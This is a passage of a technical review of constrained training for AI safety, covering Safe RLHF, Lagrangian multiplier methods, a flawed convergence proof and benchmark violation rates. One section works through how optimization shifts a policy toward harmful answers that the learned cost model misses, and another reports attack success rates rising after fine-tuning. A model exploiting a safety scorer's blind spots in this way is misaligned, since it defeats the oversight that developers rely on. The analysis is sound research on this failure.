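Estimates of that sum from samples can be badly wrong. With β = 0.1, an answer whose net score r − λc is 1 higher than the others gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight. If the reference model gives this answer once in 22,000 samples, it contributes as much to $Z_\lambda$ as all other answers together, but 1,000 samples would miss it about 96% of the time.

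### Ways to choose the multiplier

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the network and updating the multiplier, which it adjusts using a moving average of recent cost scores. This corrects for the network's limitations, because the scores are computed on the network's own outputs. But plain alternating updates can oscillate, so there is no guarantee that the last network has converged.

The algorithm also differs from the problem above in two ways. First, it updates the logarithm of λ by an amount proportional to λ times the violation, so λ itself changes in proportion to λ². Once λ has fallen to 0.1, a given violation changes it about a hundred times less than at λ = 1. Second, the algorithm splits the KL penalty between reward and cost, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward is β(1+λ)/2 instead of a constant β.

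*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the closed form instead. It first minimizes the dual function to find the multiplier λ, then trains the network once with λ fixed. This avoids oscillation and takes much less compute than repeated training. However, λ is correct for the ideal distribution, and the method doesn't adjust it if the trained network does worse on the constraint.

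According to Li and colleagues, Botong Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a network to near-optimality for each multiplier, then use that network's measured constraint violation to choose the next multiplier. Ten multiplier updates therefore require ten training runs. Each run is still only approximate, and ties between networks can remain.

Li and colleagues designed their optimistic method to avoid both the fixed multiplier and the repeated training. It makes a trial update before each actual one, as Ding and colleagues' method does, and needs only a few gradient steps per round, as Safe RLHF does.

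### The optimistic theorem

Their main theorem concerns arbitrary distributions over answers. It assumes a Slater margin, scores of at most R in absolute value, and a reference model that gives every possible answer a probability of at least $p_{\min}>0$. With hats for the values after t rounds and stars for the solution, the claimed bound is

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\hat\pi_t)\big]+\|\lambda^\star-\hat\lambda_t\|^2\le K\rho^{\,t-1},$$

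where K depends on the starting point. For one constraint, ρ is the largest of 3R/(3R+β), R/(2R+β) and 50/63. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, ρ is 0.968, so the bound halves about every 21 rounds.

The smallest of N probabilities that sum to one is at most 1/N. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so $p_{\min}$ is at most 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. Li and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that a language model gives every token a positive probability. A tiny value would matter little for this theorem, because the formula for ρ does not contain $p_{\min}$, and $p_{\min}$ affects the starting distance only through its logarithm.

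The claimed rate itself is wrong, however. A lemma in the proof multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. With the values used in the proof, the lemma implies

$$(a+b+c)^2\ge\frac{a^2}{4}-\frac{b^2}{12}+\frac{c^2}{9},$$

which fails for a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.36. In the proof, this case corresponds to a multiplier that stays where it is, a distance of 1 from the solution.

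The proof is flawed, and the theorem itself is also false, as a small example shows. Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 1 and a safe one 0.999. Their constraint scores are −0.0007 and 0.0003 respectively, the average score must be at least 0, and the reference model gives the risky answer 30% of the time. The optimal multiplier is then 1. With R = 1, β = 0.1 and the recommended step size, the multiplier moves by at most 0.00012 per round. If it starts at 0, it is still below 0.06 after 500 rounds, so its squared error is at least 0.88, while the theorem's bound on that error is less than one in a million. The method may still converge, but its convergence rate must depend on how much the constraint scores differ between answers.

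For networks, Li and colleagues' bound includes an additional error term that more training does not remove. If each update misses its target parameters by ϵ on average, this term grows like $\epsilon/p_{\min}^2$. At $p_{\min}=10^{-450}$, ϵ would have to be far below 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ for the bound to be informative. Even with only 1,000 possible answers and ϵ of one in a million, the term exceeds 190 when R and the remaining constant are 1 and β = 0.1. The proof also treats the set of network policies as convex, although the theorem assumes only that the set of parameters is convex. A Slater margin within the network class therefore does not ensure the strong duality that the proof uses.

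In the one-state problem with the KL penalty, the optimistic method converged with a multiplier step of 0.6, but the plain method did not. A linear approximation near the solution shows that the plain method would also converge with a step below about 0.24, because the KL penalty damps its updates.

### Harm rates and thresholds in experiments

Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but has little safety training, in several rounds. In each round, crowdworkers labelled new answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, the researchers also searched for prompts that made the current model fail. The evaluation set combined prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts found in these searches. Crowdworkers judged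 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, against 2.45% for the final model. In comparisons, human evaluators also found the final model more helpful.

This is a large improvement in the quantity that matters most, but it does not show whether the model met the constraint. The main evaluation reports harm labels, pairwise comparisons and scatter plots of scores from a separately trained cost model. It does not compare the final model's average cost on held-out prompts with the threshold of −3.

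The researchers also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. In GPT-4's comparisons, none of these models matched Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports adjusting the weight during training, though a finer search between 1 and 5 might have narrowed the difference.

Results from a different starting model were much worse. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with several others on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. Safe RLHF raised the share of successful attacks on all seven benchmarks, including from 7.5% to 41.3% on HarmBench and from 1.4% to 14.4% on AdvBench. Two versions of the one-shot method stayed near the original model on HarmBench, at 6.8% and 8.8%.

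Niu and colleagues had an interest in strong results for their own method and may have tuned the others less well. But a constraint that works as intended could also produce this result. If the starting model's average cost is well below the threshold, the multiplier shrinks, and training can let the cost rise toward the threshold to gain helpfulness. A developer who wants a model to become no more harmful than it already is has to set the threshold at the model's current average cost.

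Li and colleagues tested their optimistic method on Alpaca-7B with about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. They deliberately used large steps, with a learning rate five times that of Safe RLHF and a multiplier step at least 12 times as large. In training, the model satisfied the constraint with the optimistic method but became less safe with plain updates. The optimistic method also had better average scores at evaluation. This shows that optimism can stabilize a run with large steps, but not that it improves a well-tuned one. The evaluation used learned scorers, as training did, so it provides no separate evidence about harm.

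Other successors change the constraint or the training method. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of cost scores instead of their average, while SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The high-confidence version by Chittepu and colleagues is the one whose algorithm tests the threshold on held-out data.

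### A cost that a program can check

Some constraints can be checked without a learned scorer. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trained models to turn questions into database queries. The reward is 1 if the query returns the correct result. Five constraints each require at least 95% of responses to pass a check, such as having the right format or containing a query that runs. The others concern the length of the response and of its parts.

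Chen and colleagues also bound the duality gap for networks by

$$(\beta+B+B\|\lambda\|_1)\,\nu,$$

where B bounds the scores and ν measures how closely networks can approximate any policy. With β = 0.1, B = 1, multipliers that sum to 5 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.061. As written, their assumption allows a different network for each prompt, but the bound needs one network that works for all prompts. Like other duality results, it also leaves open whether the trained network is feasible.

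They trained on 5,000 examples. On the test set of Spider, a standard benchmark, the model with 3 billion parameters answered 81.3% of questions correctly, against 79.7% for their reproduction of a method with hand-designed rewards. All five pass rates rose and then levelled off during training. The benchmark results measure only whether answers were correct, not whether the constraints were met. The larger model answered 86.7% of the same test set correctly. Since a correct query must run, at least 86.7% of its queries ran, which is compatible with 95% but doesn't establish it.

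The developer could test whether a fine-tuned model satisfies a constraint by checking its responses to 1,000 fresh questions. If at least 962 pass, the true pass rate is above 95% with 95% confidence. However, a response can pass a check without serving its purpose. For example, a model can satisfy a minimum length by padding its response.

### How optimization finds the cost model's errors

The cost models in Safe RLHF correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers as harmful or harmless. These accuracies were measured on answers from the models that produced the test data. Fine-tuning then changes which answers are common, and the closed form shows in which direction.

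Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are harmless. Another 9% are harmful and the cost model detects them, while the last 1% are harmful but look harmless to it. The cost model thus detects nine out of ten harmful answers. Suppose also that harmful answers earn a reward 1 higher, since they comply with the request, and that the measured harm rate may be at most 1%. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy has the following answers:

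| Kind of answer | Reference model | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 37% |
| Harmful and detected | 9% | 1% |
| Harmful and missed | 1% | 62% |

The policy meets the constraint exactly, but its true harm rate has risen from 10% to 63%, and the cost model now detects fewer than one harmful answer in 60. Theorems about the optimizer don't help here, because the optimizer has found the correct solution. Keeping the policy closer to the reference model, with β = 0.5, reduces the true harm rate to 8.5%.

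Collecting new labels in each round, as Safe RLHF does, can expose such errors before the next round. Human evaluation of the final model can also expose them. Scores from the cost model used in training cannot, yet several papers rely on those scores. *BeaverTails* (2023) concludes that a model has become more harmless because the scores from its own static cost model fell. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses one cost model for both training and evaluation.

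A developer could make the cost model pessimistic, for instance by training several cost models and constraining the highest of their scores. If that score is never below the true harm, a policy that meets the constraint is safe on the same prompts. But models trained on the same labels tend to miss the same things. In the example, a second cost model that catches half of the answers the first one missed still leaves a true harm rate of 46%. The one-shot paper leaves imperfect reward and safety models to future work.

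### Prompts and the average

The constraint averages over the prompts that the developer chose for training. Safe RLHF included prompts unrelated to safety and adjusted the proportions in each round. If dangerous prompts have an average cost of 5 and ordinary ones −5, a mix with 20% dangerous prompts averages −3 and meets the limit, while a mix with 40% averages −1 and does not. Adding harmless prompts therefore relaxes the limit on the dangerous ones. Users send their own mix of prompts, and attackers send only those they expect to work. Safe RLHF also trains on single exchanges, so its average does not cover long conversations.

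Rectified penalties stop ordinary prompts from compensating for dangerous ones. If $\bar c(x)$ is the average cost of the answers to prompt x, the constraint becomes

$$\mathbb E_x\big[\max\{\bar c(x),0\}\big]\le0.$$

A prompt with an average cost of −5 now contributes zero, so it cannot offset a prompt with an average cost of 5. In principle, this limit also holds for any new mix of the same prompts. Harmless answers to a prompt can still offset harmful ones to the same prompt, and the limit does not cover prompts absent from training.

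Like an anytime constraint, this stricter constraint has no Slater margin. Its multiplier can only rise, and the problem is infeasible if the cost model gives every answer to even one common prompt a positive score. Allowing a small positive total restores the margin, but some prompts can then exceed the limit again.

Inference-time methods apply the constraint to the prompt the user sends. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates an answer. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), samples possible continuations at each token, estimates their final scores, and shifts the token probabilities to satisfy a threshold on the expected score.

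SITAlign supports its choice of threshold with a test on answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers with a harmlessness score of at least −12 to be harmless, so several percent of the answers that pass could still be harmful.

SITAlign also has to find a multiplier at every token. To save time, it approximates the dual function by a quadratic around λ = 0 and uses the minimum of that quadratic. The resulting multiplier can be much too small. For example, if half of the possible continuations are harmful, all are otherwise equally good, and the limit on harm is 1%, a quadratic approximation of this kind gives a multiplier that still allows harm 12.3% of the time. The paper's first theorem does not rule out such a violation, because it assumes the exact multiplier and bounds only the loss in the Lagrangian. A developer could score each finished answer for harm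 and reject those that score too high, but harmful answers that the scorer rates too low would still pass.

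## Safety claims and measured violations compared with the theorems

Many readers know a theorem only from a paper's title, abstract or introduction, which may present a result about an average or a dual value as a guarantee for the trained model. The difference matters in practice because agents trained under constraints often exceed their limits in benchmark tests, though less often than agents trained without constraints.

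### Claims and the theorems behind them

| Claim | Source | What the theorem covers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions are "guaranteed to behave in the desired way" | Chamon and Ribeiro | Exact solutions of the sampled problem, within a tolerance | Supported under conditions missing from the sentence |
| Training yields "a locally optimal, feasible solution" | Paternain and colleagues | The dual value | Not supported |
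| "There is (almost) no price to pay by parametrizing the policies" | Paternain and colleagues | The dual value | Not supported for the policy that training returns |
| "zero constraint violations" | Bai and colleagues | Expected cost, averaged over training runs | Supported under conditions missing from the abstract |
| "stronger guarantees under less restrictive assumptions" | Lu and colleagues | One final policy, with exact gradients | Mostly supported |
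| "certified hard-violation control" | Zhou and colleagues | The sum of positive violations over all episodes | Supported, with limits stated in the text |
| Constraints "build compliance into the problem specification itself" | Ramirez and colleagues | No theorem | Supported for the problem, not for the trained model |

In a statement on broader impact, Chamon and Ribeiro claim that their theory allows learning to be used in critical applications with "little tolerance for failure". But even an exact solution can violate constraints within the tolerances of PACC learning, and their theorem on the training algorithm bounds only the value of the Lagrangian.

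They then warn that solutions are not necessarily safe or fair, but this warning covers only the choice of constraints, not the case where a developer chooses the right ones and gets a network that violates them. They are more careful in the introduction, where they write that "any solution automatically satisfies the requirements" but go on to explain that such a solution is hard to find and may not generalize.

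Paternain and colleagues promise a feasible solution in their introduction, but their convergence theorem bounds only the dual function at the final multipliers, not how much any policy violates the constraints. Their claim about parametrization also depends on a bound on the dual value, and the corrected bound is much weaker than the printed one.

Bai and colleagues motivate their work with power systems and autonomous vehicles, where they say violations "could be catastrophic in practice". Their guarantee does not fit these examples well, because it allows one training run to violate the constraint if other runs have enough slack. An operator who trains one controller for a power grid relies on a single run.

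Lu and colleagues' result is closer to what a developer needs, because it holds for a single final policy and requires no coverage assumption. However, some of its conditions are not clearly weaker than those of earlier results, and it applies to a neural network only if training changes the last layer alone.

Zhou and colleagues are the most explicit about limits. They disclaim "per-episode safety during learning" and say that their bounds leave out the full trajectories an agent follows to reach the states where it collects data. If a robot collided with something on the way to those states, the collision would not count toward the violation that the theorem bounds.

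### Overstatement by authors and by those who cite them

The claims by Chamon and Ribeiro and by Paternain and colleagues go beyond their own theorems. Later papers also sometimes overstate the results they cite. For example, Lu and colleagues list four earlier papers as proving that a mixture policy is near-optimal and nearly feasible. One of them, the 2019 paper by Paternain and colleagues, instead proves a theorem about the dual value. Other papers on the list do prove a result for mixtures.

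The 2025 paper on charging electric buses makes the same mistaken inference from a zero duality gap that Paternain and colleagues made in 2019, so responsibility for the error is shared.

Some authors use the theory carefully. Ramirez and colleagues cite Chamon and Ribeiro for the point that constraint satisfaction can generalize beyond the training data, and add "but not always well enough". Zhou and colleagues correctly infer from strong duality only that the right multiplier recovers the optimal value. These examples are too few to show how common either kind of overstatement is.

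### Average costs in benchmarks

Researchers usually test constrained agents in simulators. Safety Gym, from 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium include tasks such as reaching a goal without entering hazard zones or running without breaking a speed limit. The usual constraint is an average cost of at most 25 per episode.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster benchmark of this kind, with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each method ten times on each task at each level, for 500 million steps per run. Most of the methods extend PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the number of tasks, out of eight, on which each method kept the average cost below 25.

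| Method | How it treats cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Small policy updates with a bound on expected cost | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| PPO-PID | Learned multiplier with control terms | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| CRPO | Improves reward or reduces cost, depending on the estimated cost | 6 | 5 | 3 |
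| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Sauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 2 | 1 | 0 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of 24 cases, even though its alternating updates can oscillate, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. CRPO met the limit in only 14 cases, although Bai and colleagues credit it with a convergence guarantee for both reward and violation. Sauté, whose original paper has "almost surely safe" in its title, met it in six. These results show that a stronger theoretical guarantee is a poor guide to which method will work. They don't refute any theorem, because a network trained for a fixed number of steps may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

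Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint as a limit that must hold "regardless of the initial state", but measure an average over 128 test episodes. A policy could pass this test and still exceed the limit from some initial states. They also trained agents on camera images instead of direct measurements of the surroundings. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, and on the other three, the constrained methods did not reliably stay within the limit.

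Violations were about as common in a study with much shorter training. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) trained five existing methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks for one to three million steps. The average cost exceeded the limit of 25 in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and task, although in eight of these it did so by less than 3.

Stricter limits were harder to meet. On four of the tasks, Liu and colleagues also trained the five methods with limits of 15 and 5. Of the 20 combinations of task and method, six exceeded the limit when it was 25, 11 when it was 15 and 13 when it was 5. The worst average cost was 390, with a limit of 5. Safety requirements often call for strict limits, so results at the usual limit of 25 may be too optimistic.

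### What an average over training runs can hide

An average over several trained policies can meet the limit even if one of them violates it badly. Liu and colleagues trained five policies with one Lagrangian method on a hopping task. The average cost was 17.1, well below the limit of 25, but the standard deviation was 34.1. If four of the policies had zero cost and the fifth had a cost of 85.5 in every episode, the mean would be 17.1 and the standard deviation 34.2.

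Other combinations could give the same figures, but the method's results on a running task show a similar pattern. The mean cost there was 195.3 and the standard deviation 389.3, as if one of the five policies had a cost of about 977 in every episode and the others had none. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so that policy would break the speed limit almost all the time. If so, a developer who picked one of the five at random to deploy would have a one in five chance of getting the bad one.

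Liu and colleagues propose a method that reduces these failures. It adds a second multiplier that, unlike the ordinary one, doesn't shrink once the cost falls below the limit. During training, the method tries small random changes to the agent's action, picks one with a lower predicted violation, and updates the policy toward it. Two versions of the method kept the average cost within the limit in all 32 tests, including those with stricter limits.

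Even these policies exceeded the limit in some episodes. On one navigation task, a version of the method had a mean cost of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had cost between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could have been at most

$$\sqrt{12.6\times(25-12.6)}\approx12.5.$$

Some episodes must therefore have cost more than 25, which a limit on the average allows.

### Violations in single episodes

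Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, counted such episodes directly. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25 on MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and on a Bullet Safety-Gym task in which a car must reach a goal.

| Task | Training runs | Episodes over budget | Episodes over four times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 3 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
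| MetaDrive, medium | 5 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 10 | 39.2% | 31.6% |
| Bullet car task | 6 | 20.8% | 13.2% |

On the hard driving task, 31.6% of episodes had a cost above 100. Costs cannot be negative, so the average must be above 31.6, which violates the limit of 25. By the same reasoning, the average on the medium task is above 26. On the other two tasks, the average could still be below 25, even though about a fifth of the episodes exceeded that limit.

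PPO-Lagrangian met its limits more reliably than the other methods in the study by Tomilin and colleagues. The tasks differ, and the driving agents trained for only a million steps instead of 500 million. Tetteh and Fleming also removed the randomness from the policies' actions during testing, although training had constrained the randomized versions. A constrained problem may need a randomized policy, so this change alone could raise the cost.

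*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers Bullet tasks with a limit of 25. It attributes most algorithms' trouble finding a consistently safe policy to oscillation near the limit, which the theory predicts for plain primal-dual training.

Low cost does not always mean safe behaviour. Tetteh and Fleming also tested agents on a racing track with seven stages, and no agent completed even one stage in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of agents, average cost had a correlation of 0.99 with progress along the track, so the agents with low costs had mostly moved less. Because a constraint on cost can't distinguish careful driving from staying still, a violation rate is informative only alongside a measure of the task.

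Comparisons between methods can also depend on a few training runs. On the racing track, 8.0% of episodes with Tetteh and Fleming's own method exceeded four times the budget, compared with 2.5% and 18.3% for two versions of PPO-Lagrangian with different settings. Many studies use three to five training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a final score extended about 40% of the mean in each direction with three runs, and about 22% with five.

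### The case for constraints over penalties

None of these results makes a fixed penalty the better choice. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, the fixed penalty met the limit in 12 of 24 cases, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in 23, and the fixed penalty did much worse as the tasks became harder. A better penalty weight might have narrowed the difference, but finding one takes work.

Ramirez and colleagues wanted a neural network in which at least half of the parameters were zero, without removing many more than necessary. A systematic search for the right penalty weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. In their timing tests, constrained training took 1.6% to 5.2% longer per run. In their classification example, where an average prediction had to reach 70%, the constrained classifier was 84% accurate. The classifier trained with the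 penalty weight that came closest to the target while meeting it had 74% accuracy.

They also argue that a threshold makes developers more accountable. A developer can test whether an assistant gives harmful answers at most 1% of the time, and raising the limit to 2% is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight can relax the requirement just as much, but it looks like routine tuning. This argument holds even if training fails to meet the threshold, because the developer still knows what to test. Developers may also get a warning during training, because a multiplier that never stops rising often means that the model cannot meet the constraint.

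Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often good enough when some trade-off is acceptable. A test on fresh data is equally valid for a model trained with a penalty, so that model can also have a guarantee. The practical advantage of constrained training is that it can produce a passing model in fewer attempts.

For some requirements, Ramirez and colleagues recommend a model that cannot break the rule, rather than penalties or multipliers. For example, a network's last layer can force every commanded motor speed into a permitted range, so the speed limit holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. This works only if the developer can write the requirement as an explicit condition on the output, and nobody knows how to do that for harmful answers in general.
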